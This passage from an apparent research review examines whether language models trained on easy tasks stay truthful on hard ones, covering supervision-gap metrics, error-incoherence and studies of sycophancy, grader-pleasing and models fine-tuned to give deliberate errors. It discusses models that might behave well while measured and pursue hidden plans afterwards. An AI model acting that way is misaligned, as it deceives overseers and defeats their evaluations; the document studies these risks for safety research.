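Errors of this size are normal. With 400 hard questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. The floor and the ceiling also have sampling errors, and if these cause the measured ceiling to fall below the measured floor, the ratio changes sign.

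The precision of Hase and colleagues' estimates varied widely. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require combining several facts, they estimated a ratio of 0.72 from 427 hard questions, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.93. That interval includes 0, which would mean that easy training was useless, and values well above 1. The estimate was 0.97 ± 0.59 for college science questions and 0.96 ± 0.10 for school science questions sorted by grade, of which they had 1,588 hard ones.

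These intervals come from repeatedly resampling both the test questions and the five training runs, so they also allow for luck in the choice of training examples. Scoring the models on all the StrategyQA questions instead of only the hard ones shrank the interval to ±0.32. But most of those questions aren't hard, so the narrower interval doesn't apply to the results on hard questions.

Because the ratio is unstable when the gap is small, experimenters should report all three scores next to it, along with the distance in points from the easy-trained score to the ceiling, which stays stable. They can also decide in advance how large the gap must be before they report a ratio. When they combine several sets of tasks, it is safer to divide the total gain by the total gap than to average the separate ratios, because one set with a tiny gap can dominate the average.

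A floor can also be too low. On the GSM8K word problems, Llama 2 70B got 4.8% right without solved examples and 56% with eight of them. Eight examples can hardly teach a model that much arithmetic, so they probably helped mostly by showing it how to set out its work. A floor that low pushes the ratio towards 1. If the easy-trained score is 50 and the ceiling is 56, the ratio is 0.88 with a floor of 5 but only 0.45 with a floor of 45. The copy that gets trivial examples in the right format can serve as a second, fairer floor.

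### What the ceiling includes

Training on hard tasks would ideally only bring out abilities the model already had, but it may also teach new ones, which raises the ceiling. An easy-trained copy could then use all of its original ability and still get a low ratio, which could be mistaken for a motive failure.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, found signs of this while building GENIES, a benchmark that tests how well training carries over to different kinds of data. They trained reward models, based on Meta's LLaMA language models, to choose the better of two responses to an instruction. Some instructions were logic puzzles that gave clues about the densities of materials, such as "F is denser than G", and asked which was, for example, the second densest. After fine-tuning on hard puzzles, a model with 7 billion parameters got 99% of new ones right, which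 the researchers considered suspiciously good. The puzzles follow a simple procedure, so fine-tuning may have created a new mechanism for solving them.

Hard tasks can also contain accidental clues to the answer. In Clymer and colleagues' tests of sycophancy, the habit of pandering to the user's opinions, the correct answers always appeared with particular prompts, so a model could reach a high ceiling by recognising the prompts instead of learning to resist the user. The researchers made versions of such datasets without the clues and measured the ceiling on those. To limit how much the models could learn, they used at most 650 examples from each hard dataset. They also compared seven training methods and took the best result as the ceiling, since a poor method would have made the model seem less able than it was.

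Too little training on hard examples creates the opposite problem, a ceiling below what the model can do. One way to check is to train several copies of the model on increasing numbers of hard examples. If the score jumps after a handful, the model probably had the ability already, but if it climbs slowly over hundreds, the model may be learning a new skill. Clymer and colleagues did something similar when they replaced 6 of 650 training examples with examples from the test data. This raised accuracy dramatically in some cases, including one of the sycophancy tests. Six examples are unlikely to teach a skill, so the earlier failure in those cases was probably not due to a lack of ability.

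### Elicitation and differential elicitation

Clymer and colleagues introduced two scores that correct for ability in a slightly different way. Let *S* be the model's accuracy on the test data after training on other data, such as easier tasks. Let *T* be its accuracy after training on the same kind of data as the test, with accidental clues removed where necessary, and let *Z* be its accuracy without any of this training. In an easy-to-hard test, *S* is the easy-trained score, *T* is the ceiling and *Z* is the floor.

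Elicitation = *S* / *T*

Differential elicitation = (*S* − *Z*) / *T*

Elicitation is meant to be the share of questions a model gets right out of those it can get right. Suppose a model trained on English instructions scores 60% on Spanish ones. If training on Spanish raises this only to 62%, elicitation is 0.97, and the model is mainly limited by knowing little Spanish. If training on Spanish raises it to 90%, elicitation is 0.67, which suggests that the model had an ability it didn't use after English training.

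Elicitation scores include anything the model could already do before training. A model may have read so many good answers in pre-training that it follows most instructions well without fine-tuning. Differential elicitation subtracts the untrained model's score, called the floor, to measure only what the training added. Clymer and colleagues set their floor by checking which of the two responses the untrained model assigned a higher probability as text.

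For the three invented models, the scores are:

| Model | Elicitation | Differential elicitation | Highest possible differential elicitation | Supervision gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| Middle | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.7 |
| Large | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.4 |

A model would get the highest possible differential elicitation, (*T* − *Z*) / *T*, if easy training took it to its ceiling. Dividing differential elicitation by this maximum gives the supervision gap recovered, so the two scores contain the same information on different scales. Differential elicitation is the more stable score when the floor and ceiling are close, because it divides by the ceiling alone, but a value such as 0.14 is hard to interpret without the maximum. Across the 15 pairs of datasets in GENIES, the maximum averaged 48%, and the best training method reached 12%.

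Guessing can inflate elicitation. A model that guesses at random between two responses gets 50% right. If its ceiling is 60%, its elicitation is 50/60, or 0.83, even though it has used none of its ability. Measuring the supervision gap recovered avoids this as long as the floor is at least chance.

None of these scores can show which rule a model follows. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a high *T* doesn't show that the model has any general concept of following instructions. Their reward models often did well on unfamiliar tasks while relying on something else. When a model falls short of its ceiling, experimenters also need to look at which wrong answers it gives.

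### Consistent and random errors

If a model answers a hard question wrongly 30 times, it may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one on each attempt. A model that follows an unintended rule should tend to give the same wrong answer, whereas one that is guessing should not. Hägele and colleagues measure the difference by splitting a model's error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

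Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer. Variance is how far individual answers spread around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence:

Error-incoherence = variance / error

The researchers score the model on a set of questions by adding up the variance and dividing it by the total error. The score ranges from 0, when the model always gives the same answer, to 1, when all of its error comes from variation between attempts.

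The Brier score, which is based on squared differences, is the easiest version to work through by hand. If a question has four options and A is correct, the correct answer is the list (1, 0, 0, 0), and a model that chooses B gives (0, 1, 0, 0).

If the model always chooses B, its average answer is (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared bias is (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2. The variance is 0 because the answer never changes.

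If the model chooses at random, its average answer is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The squared bias is (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75. Each answer is as far from the average as the correct answer is, so the variance is also 0.75. The total error is therefore 1.5, and error-incoherence is 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.5. Error-incoherence is below 1 because the average of many random guesses is still far from the correct answer.

Two more cases show a limit of the measure:

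| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice among all four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, B once in ten | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

In the last two rows, every wrong answer is B. The errors are consistent, but error-incoherence is still 0.5 and 0.9 because switching between a right answer and a wrong one counts as variance. A model that gives the same misleading answer on one attempt in ten would therefore look very incoherent. To catch this, experimenters can also record the share of wrong attempts that give the most common wrong answer. That share is 100% in these two rows, compared with about a third for a model that guesses.

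For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly report a version of error-incoherence based on cross-entropy, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The Brier version gave similar results. They avoided calculating error-incoherence from right-or-wrong scores. If a model's most common answer is wrong, giving a different answer can only help, so variance sometimes reduces the error, and bias and variance no longer simply add up to the total error over a set of questions.

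In statistics, bias and variance usually describe a model's errors across many training runs. Hägele and colleagues instead take one trained model and vary the examples in the prompt and the random sampling of its output. An easy-to-hard test has both variation between training runs and variation within each trained model. Suppose that three training runs produce three copies, and each copy always repeats one wrong answer, but the answer differs from copy to copy. If the experimenters pool the answers, the errors look random even though each copy is consistent. They should calculate bias and variance for each copy first and then compare the copies.

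### Results from existing models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included graduate-level science questions from GPQA, general exam questions from MMLU, and 500 software problems from SWE-bench, which checks a model's code with automatic tests. The researchers also asked the models questions related to AI risk, such as whether they would accept being disconnected.

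For each exam and science question, the researchers collected 30 answers, three with each of ten different sets of examples in the prompt. When they checked this with 100 answers per question, the overall averages stabilized after about 30 answers, but estimates for individual questions may need more. This matters for an easy-to-hard test, where experimenters may want to examine particular hard questions.

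Error-incoherence rose with difficulty, measured by how long the models reasoned or how many actions they took. It rose in all the main groups of tasks, but at different rates. On the software problems, for example, o4-mini started with higher error-incoherence, but o3-mini's rose faster. Longer attempts at a question were also more incoherent than shorter attempts at the same question, though about equally accurate.

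Some of the questions about AI risk were open-ended. For these, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the lists varied. They could not measure bias because these questions had no single correct answer.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. This is because bias fell at a similar rate at every level of difficulty as the models grew, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions and so made up more of the remaining error. On the hardest exam questions, errors became more incoherent with size in Google's Gemma 3 family but not in Meta's Llama 3. Reasoning length predicted how incoherent the errors were better than model size did.

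The researchers also trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance but not bias. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. Averaging is also a simple way to check whether a model's mistakes in an easy-to-hard test are mostly random, because it corrects random mistakes but not systematic ones.

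The researchers used existing models and did not train any of them only on easy tasks. The study therefore offers a method for easy-to-hard tests but doesn't show whether easy training makes errors on hard tasks more consistent. To find out, experimenters would need to measure bias and variance on the hard tasks for the untrained copy, the easy-trained copy and the hard-trained copy that sets the ceiling. If easy training turns scattered errors into consistent ones and hard training doesn't, the model has probably learned a rule from the easy tasks that gives wrong answers on the hard ones.

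### Disputes over the results

Soon after the study's release in early 2026, RobertM (2026) objected to its use of the word "incoherence" in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused or works against itself, but the study measured only the share of error due to variance. One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment. Hägele and colleagues had used "incoherence" in their ICLR conference abstract and later changed the term to "error-incoherence".

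RobertM also thought that the study overemphasised the cases where larger models were more incoherent, when the results for size were mixed at best. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, replied that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets. Two of the three settings in the study's main comparison showed a clear positive relationship. But one was the experiment with small networks, and the other was a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence. The survey had 15 participants and measured opinions, so it is weak evidence of how language models make errors. The third setting, which used language models, gave the mixed result.

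The finding about difficulty is stronger, but its meaning is also in dispute. One commenter on RobertM's post called it obvious, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, and unless misalignment also increases with difficulty, ordinary mistakes will make up a growing share of the error. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a longer attempt at the same question may be able to justify more of the answer options than a shorter one. The answers would then vary more because of how the questions work, whatever model was answering them. The post accepts that longer reasoning and error-incoherence go together but doubts that this shows anything about the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, each with its own causes and remedies.

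Another commenter pointed out that random behaviour can be the best strategy. A good rock-paper-scissors player varies its moves unpredictably, so a measure that counts variation as error would penalise good play. This is a problem for games and creative writing, but much less of one for an easy-to-hard test in which every hard question has one known answer.

RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about whether low bias is reassuring. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its tiny error comes from variance, but that is no guarantee that it won't pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein considered this a much better position, because any unintended goal would probably change from one attempt to the next. He also said that a model with a hidden plan would consistently produce an unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias. In a separate exchange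 with a commenter who defended the study, RobertM wrote that such a model could look friendly while people were measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein is right about a plan that affects the measured answers, but if the model waits until the test is over, neither bias nor variance will reveal the plan.

The same commenter connected the study to the idea that a system's capabilities may carry over to new conditions when its alignment does not. Such a system should fail consistently, because it is competent enough to pursue the wrong objective. Mostly random errors are therefore some evidence against this kind of failure. The commenter thought the study's evidence was extremely weak but welcomed a way of collecting such evidence.

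### Why a consistent error need not be a goal

Hägele and colleagues link bias to misalignment because a misaligned system would consistently produce outcomes that people don't want. But RobertM objected that bias can also come from a lack of ability. The smallest networks in the step-by-step experiment had no hidden aim, but they had high bias because they could not follow the path. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is also perfectly consistent, and Sohl-Dickstein accepted that the measure would count it as coherent.

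A model can make consistent errors for many ordinary reasons. A popular misconception may have appeared thousands of times in its pre-training data. The model may confuse two drugs with similar names, or tend to choose the first option when it is unsure. The answer key can also be wrong. Hägele and colleagues' calculation assumes that every key is correct, so if the key to a four-option question is wrong, a perfect model gets the maximum squared bias of 2 and a variance of 0.

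They also divide bias into two parts: the difference between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the difference between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. On the easy tasks in an easy-to-hard test, the second part should be close to zero because the labels are correct. But the instrumental policy fits those labels as well as honesty does, so the split can't show in advance which one the training has produced.

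Experimenters can learn more by looking at which wrong answers the model consistently gives. Suppose an easy-trained model consistently gets 100 hard four-option questions wrong. For each question, the experimenters have already recorded the wrong answer that a poorly informed grader would believe. If the model's errors had nothing to do with the grader, they would match the grader's answer about 33 times. If they match 80 times, the model may have learned to please the grader, or it may share the grader's misconceptions. Comparing it with the untrained copy helps distinguish these explanations. If the copy already gave the grader's answer on 75 of the same questions, the errors probably come from pre-training, but if it did so on only 35, the easy training is the more likely cause.

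## How far accuracy carries from easy to hard tasks

A model trained only on easy tasks may do worse on hard ones even if nothing in its training favours wrong answers. Experimenters need to know how large this effect is before they attribute a low score to the instrumental policy or some other motive. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that measure only accuracy. In two from 2024, training on easy tasks worked surprisingly well, but later results are more mixed.

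### Easy examples for hard questions

Hase and colleagues tested models on school science, on high-school and college questions in science and mathematics from MMLU, on StrategyQA and on GSM8K. Their main model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, in the version that had only gone through pre-training. With eight or ten easy examples in the prompt, it recovered between 72% and 100% of the supervision gap on hard questions:

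| Questions | Easy examples | Hard questions | Supervision gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science, by grade | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 0.96 |
| School science, by expert rating | 1 out of 3 | 3 out of 3 | 0.98 |
| School science, by kind of thinking | Remembering, understanding | Analysing, evaluating | 1.00 |
| MMLU | High school | College | 0.97 |
| StrategyQA | 1 or 2 facts to combine | 4 or 5 facts | 0.72 |
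| GSM8K | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 0.79 |

The two lowest values come from the tasks that require several steps of reasoning, but these values are also among the least certain. The high values for school science represent small gains. The model already got 86% of all the science questions right without examples, and ten randomly chosen examples raised this to 92%.

The ratio stayed near 100% on the college questions for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so easy training remained about as effective as the models grew. It became less effective as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions increased. When the largest model was tested on college questions, eighth-grade science examples gave 74% of the benefit of college examples, and third-grade examples gave 57%.

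People mislabel hard tasks more often than easy ones. Hase and colleagues simulated this by giving some of the training examples wrong labels. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, probes trained on the easy examples did better on the college questions than probes trained on the hard examples.

Ten examples can't teach a model college physics, and the fine-tuned models typically received only 12 updates. Hase and colleagues therefore think that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has. They mention that the model may represent internally whether a statement is true, and that training may encourage it to answer from this representation, which would work the same way for easy and hard questions. Drawing out existing knowledge would also explain why older models did worse. In earlier research, BERT, a much smaller language model, answered common-sense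 questions less well after training on easy ones. BERT had learned less in pre-training, so the examples had less to draw out.

If this explanation is right, training on easy tasks should fail when the model lacks the skill that the hard tasks need. Hase and colleagues cite a case that fits, in which GPT-3.5 struggled with simple mathematical problems that took more steps than those it was fine-tuned on.

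### Judging hard solutions after training on easy ones

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues tried to improve a model's accuracy on hard problems by training it on easy ones to judge solutions as well as write them. They used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard, and withheld the solutions to the hard problems. Their models were the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics.

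1. They fine-tuned a generator, the model that writes solutions, on worked solutions to easy problems.
2. They trained a reward model on easy problems to predict whether each step of a solution is correct. Some versions also learned to predict whether the final answer is correct.
3. The generator wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the reward model scored them. Solutions that reached the same answer pooled their scores, and the answer with the highest total won.
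4. In a separate experiment, they used the reward model's scores to train the generator further by reinforcement learning. The generator practised on problems from all five levels, but the researchers supplied correct answers only for the easy ones.

The test was MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from all five levels. The 34-billion-parameter generator reached 52.5% when the reward model scored 1,024 solutions to each problem. A majority vote among 256 solutions, without a reward model, reached 46.0%. The 7-billion-parameter generator reached 34.0% after reinforcement learning, slightly more than the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all levels.

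These scores include the easy problems, which account for most of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The smaller generator's score rose from 44.1% to 53.8% on levels 1 to 3, but only from 14.9% to 16.0% on levels 4 and 5, or from 39 to 42 of the 262 problems. Training with a different reinforcement learning method on only the easy problems also produced a score of 16.0% on the hard ones, so the reward model's scores on hard problems may have contributed nothing. When the researchers used that method to train on all the levels, the score on hard problems fell to 10.7%.

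The evidence from choosing among solutions is stronger. Sun and colleagues found that the reward model's advantage over a majority vote was larger on hard problems than on easy ones. They also used a reward model trained on introductory programming problems to choose among 16 programs for each harder problem. With the larger model, this solved 10.7% of the interview-level problems, compared with 3.3% for a single attempt. At least one of the 16 programs was correct for 18.3% of these problems, so the reward model chose a correct program for more than half of the problems that had one.

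Judging solutions probably carries over to hard problems better than generating them does, because it requires less. A generator has to find a whole sequence of correct steps, and one mistake can ruin the answer, while a reward model only has to recognise the mistake. Many steps in a level 5 solution are ordinary algebra that also appears at level 2, so a model that learned to check them on easy problems can check them on hard ones. It can also improve the choice among many solutions without being right every time, as long as it tends to score correct solutions higher.

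*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) supports this with a proof about language models whose own probabilities serve as the scores. Such a model can learn to score every correct answer above every wrong one while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor. If that chance was one in a billion before training, it may still be tiny afterwards. One of the paper's examples is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, which is easy to check but can be very hard to find.

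Models still get worse at judging solutions as problems get harder. *ProcessBench* (2024), which tests whether models can find mistakes in mathematical solutions, found that reward models of this kind generalised poorly to challenging problems. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) reports that one trained on human labels of MATH solutions scored 68.2 out of 100 on primary-school word problems, 62.6 on MATH, and 50.7 and 44.3 on two sets of olympiad-level problems. The general reasoning model o1-mini fell only from 93.2 to 82.4 over the same four sets. This suggests that much of the reward model's decline was avoidable, but the comparison didn't include a copy trained on olympiad solutions, so we don't know how well the reward model could have scored.

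Both 2024 studies used models that are now far out of date. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, measured 76% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any extra training, more than twice what Sun and colleagues achieved with a model of the same size. The absolute scores from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how current models perform, and a test with current models needs harder problems.

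### Weaker transfer across ten levels

Kordi and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion. They used the answers of thousands of models to rank questions by difficulty and divided them into ten levels. They then fine-tuned seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. The models gained most on neighbouring levels, and some fell below the floor on distant ones.

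On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the largest model trained on the easiest level did well on nearby levels, but its results quickly got worse towards the upper half of the difficulty range. On school science questions, training on any level changed almost nothing. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer, while the Llama models showed none for most levels. Training on hard questions wasn't a general solution either, because it made the models worse at easy questions on a set of varied reasoning tasks.

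Kordi and colleagues think earlier studies may have overestimated transfer, partly because those studies relied on human judgments of difficulty. For example, the hardest tenth of the science questions for models includes a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. The easiest tenth includes an eighth-grade question about the effects of a dam. If the groups people label easy and hard overlap this much for models, moving from one to the other is a smaller step than it appears.

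Their ranking seems dependable. When they recalculated it with a random quarter of the models, the order of the questions hardly changed (the rank correlation was at least 0.998). They also checked the hardest levels for faulty answer keys and found only a few, such as five in GSM8K, less than 4% of that level's questions. But Hase and colleagues' result is still relevant even if some of their hard questions were easy for the models, because an easy-to-hard test depends on what people can check.

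The size of the gap between training and test difficulty explains part of the disagreement. Hase and colleagues also saw transfer weaken as the gap grew, and ten levels allow for wider gaps. The two sets of results on MATH are hard to compare because Kordi and colleagues used only level 5 problems, which they divided into ten groups. Even their easiest group would have counted as hard in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

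The models also differed in their earlier training. Hase and colleagues' main model had never learned to follow instructions, so a few examples of any difficulty could help it a lot. Kordi and colleagues' models had already been trained to follow instructions, so they had less to gain. They could also lose some of their existing ability, because fine-tuning changed all their weights in five passes through small sets of questions, about 117 per level for school science. On MATH, fine-tuning on the supplied solutions lowered every model's score, so the researchers had to use model-written solutions instead. They also limited answers to 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, which may have cut off some longer solutions.

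The choice of baseline may matter most. Kordi and colleagues report only how much training improved a model over its untrained accuracy. They never tested a model on the difficulty level it had trained on, so they can't compare easy training with hard training on the same hard questions. Suppose a model gets 80% of hard questions right without training, 81% after easy training and 81% after hard training. Kordi and colleagues' measure would show a gain of only one point from easy training, while Hase and colleagues' measure would show that easy training recovered all of the gain from hard training. On school science, where training at any level helped little, the lack of transfer may only mean that there was little to gain.

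A missing ceiling can't explain why some models fell below their floor. They could answer more of these questions before the training, which rewarded only correct answers. In a test of honesty, an experimenter might easily mistake such a fall for a motive failure. To find out how much of the disagreement is left, someone would have to set aside some questions from each of the ten levels, train a copy of the model on the rest and calculate the supervision gap recovered.

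### Reinforcement learning on easy tasks

Much of the recent work on reasoning models uses reinforcement learning with an automatic check, such as a program that compares the model's final answer with the correct one. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used this kind of training on models that act in simulated environments over many turns. They divided the tasks in each environment into easy and hard ones by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded. They then trained copies of that model on one group or the other. Their results on the hard tasks include everything needed to calculate the supervision gap recovered:

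| Environment | Floor | Easy-trained score | Ceiling | Supervision gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 0.94 |
| Questions with a search engine | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 0.64 |
| Crafting items in a game | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 0.76 |
| Household tasks | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 0.93 |
| Moving objects in a grid world | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 0.94 |

For the 3-billion-parameter version, the ratio ranged from 0.81 to 1.18. In the crafting game, this smaller model did better on hard tasks after training on easy tasks than after training on hard ones.

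These gains are large, but much of what the models learned was probably how each environment works, which is the same for easy and hard tasks. Training in one environment helped far less in another. Training on online shopping raised the larger model's score by 58 points there, but by an average of less than 5 points in the other four environments. Training in the grid world lowered its shopping score from 29 to 10. Xi and colleagues' results show that accuracy can carry over well when hard tasks have the same rules, commands and format as easy ones.

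Pang and Wang found a much worse outcome in a setting where they could see why it happened. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function that changes one string of digits into another, and asked it to find several inputs that produce a given output. For example, if a function doubled each digit and kept only the last digit, an output of 4 could come from a 2 or a 7. A model can work backwards through the function in this way, which Pang and Wang call derivation, or guess whole strings and test them one by one, which they call enumeration.

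In training, the outputs had four to six digits and the model had to find two inputs. On new functions of the same kind, it got about 90% right and used derivation 85% of the time. When it had to find three to six inputs, it scored above 80%. On three harder sets of tasks, it used derivation less than half the time, and on the hardest it scored 6%. The functions in that set also changed the length of the string, so the tasks were unfamiliar as well as difficult. In most of its failures, the model kept guessing until it ran out of space.

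The model had learned a good method but did not use it when the tasks became harder. A probe could predict from its activations at the start of its reasoning, before it had analysed the function, which method it would use. Pang and Wang then trained another copy with half of the tasks replaced by ones in which each output has only one possible input. These tasks were not clearly harder, and the copy did about equally well on the original kind of task. But it used derivation almost twice as often on the harder sets and scored much better there. Two models with similar accuracy on easy tasks can therefore differ widely on hard ones.

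This failure is not clearly a lack of ability or a motive failure, the two categories that an easy-to-hard test tries to separate. Better training brought out a better method, so the model was more capable than its low score suggested. But no reward or grader favoured the wrong answers, so there is no sign of a motive failure. Experimenters who find a sharp fall in honesty on hard tasks should check whether the model has changed its method.

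Reinforcement learning on easy problems can also narrow the range of problems a model is able to solve. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, sorted MATH problems by how often Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved them and trained separate copies on easy and hard ones. They counted a test problem as solved if any of 128 attempts was correct:

| Test | Before training | Trained on easy problems | Trained on hard problems |
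|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 68.8% | 66.4% | 69.9% |
| Minerva | 53.9% | 49.2% | 53.0% |
| MATH-500 | 94.3% | 92.5% | 94.5% |

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model very little. The model mostly becomes more reliable at what it could already do, and makes little progress on problems that require something new. Longer training on hard problems did help the model solve some it had never solved, but it gradually forgot easier ones. This is a reason to record the results of many attempts as well as a single attempt in an easy-to-hard test, because a model that no longer finds the right answer in 128 attempts may have lost the ability during the easy training.

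Other studies differ on how hard training problems should be. *DeReason* (2026) cites an earlier finding that reinforcement learning on the hardest tenth of examples improved results by up to 47%, compared with 3% to 15% for easy examples. In *Chart-RL* (2026), models trained to read charts using easy tasks reached about 90% accuracy on those tasks, but their scores on both test sets fell slightly. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training on medium-difficulty problems worked best and training on hard problems alone worked poorly.

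The way this training works can reconcile most of these results. It reinforces the better of several attempts at a problem, so it has no effect when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Hard problems are therefore useful as long as the model sometimes solves them, while training on easy tasks can have little effect simply because they were too easy for that model.

Reinforcement learning also has no general advantage on problems very different from those used in training. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compared it with fine-tuning on worked answers, testing both on problems increasingly different from the training problems. When both methods had learned the training problems equally well, reinforcement learning did better on similar problems, but the two did about equally well on the most different ones.

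### When nothing competes with the right answer

In all these experiments, the correct answer was also the one that training rewarded, so good transfer is compatible with both honesty and the instrumental policy. A model that gives whatever answer examiners would mark as correct gets the same score in college physics as one that reports what it believes. Easy examples may encourage a model to answer from its own representation of truth, as Hase and colleagues suggest, but their results would look the same if the model had learned to answer like a textbook.

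Reward models raise the same problem. One model might learn to recognise correct steps, and another might learn to recognise steps that people would approve of. The two would give nearly the same scores on mathematics that the human labellers understood, and would differ only on mistakes that the labellers tended to miss.

Accuracy results are still useful as a baseline for tests of honesty. Suppose training on third-grade questions recovers 57% of the gap on college questions when nothing favours a wrong answer. If a test of honesty also recovers 57% over a similar gap, that is no evidence of a motive failure. If it recovers only 10%, the extra loss needs another explanation. Since the ordinary loss varies so much with the tasks, the models and the training, experimenters should measure it for their own test by running the same questions twice, once with a reason for the model to prefer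 a particular wrong answer and once without.

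## Whether truthful and intended behaviour carries over to harder tasks

Experimenters can distinguish honesty from the instrumental policy by using a competing feature, something other than truth that fits the easy training data equally well. For example, if every user in the training data is right, a model can score perfectly either by telling the truth or by agreeing with the user. Experimenters can find out which it has learned only by testing it with a user who is wrong. Models have mostly done worse in these experiments than in those that measure accuracy alone.

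### Reward models that preferred likely text

Before choosing the 15 pairs of datasets that make up GENIES, Clymer and colleagues assembled 69 pairs in eight categories. They trained a reward model on one dataset in each pair and tested it on the other. Six categories contain large but ordinary changes, such as harder instructions, another language or an unfamiliar skill. The other two contain traps, where either the wrong response is the more typically human one or a clue that pointed to the right response in training now points to the wrong one.

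The models handled the ordinary changes well. Clymer and colleagues counted an instruction as harder if fewer English speakers could judge the responses to it. They trained a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model on easy Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver picks the missing piece of a visual pattern. It scored 75% on much harder ones, where guessing would give 50%. They report this figure as accuracy in one place and elicitation in another, but the two are nearly equal when the ceiling is close to 100%, as it was for most of their datasets. Training on Python programming problems even produced 84% accuracy on American history questions.

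The results on the traps were different. After training on general instructions and exam questions, the same model preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. It favoured accurate answers when asked for inaccurate ones, yet it also favoured popular misconceptions over the truth. In each case it chose the kind of response that is common on the internet, so it had learned neither to follow instructions nor to recognise the truth.

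Clymer and colleagues compared the trained model with an untrained copy that picks whichever response is more probable as text. The trained model's choice matched the copy's on 70% of the test examples, but was right on only 66%. There is only weak evidence that the model learned to prefer probable text because the right responses in the training data were usually also the more probable ones. If that were the reason, the two models should have shared more mistakes where probability had been a better guide in training, but this correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that training picks out features common in the pre-training data, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, though they consider their evidence for this weak too.

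Larger models did better on the ordinary changes but, on average, no better on the traps. A researcher who tested only harder questions would have concluded that generalisation improves with size. Methods that read the model's activations did better than fine-tuning, but the best of them was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 GENIES pairs.

People can judge all of these tasks, so a model could pass every test by imitating human judgement. GENIES is therefore better at catching crude failures than at detecting a model that knows more than its graders and tells them what they expect.

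### Models trained to make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to give competing answers, a correct one when the prompt mentioned Alice and one with a particular mistake when it mentioned Bob. In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 14 = 47 true and 23 + 14 = 37 false. When asked whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere, he says yes if it lies in the eastern one. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models.

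The researchers then trained probes on the models' activations for Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The easiest quarter of each set of questions counted as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. They measured the difficulty of an addition problem, for instance, by the size of its smaller number. A probe can succeed on Alice's questions either by finding the truth or by predicting what the model is about to answer, but these two methods give opposite results on Bob's questions.

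They scored the probes by AUROC, which stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = *P*(true scores higher) + ½ *P*(tie)

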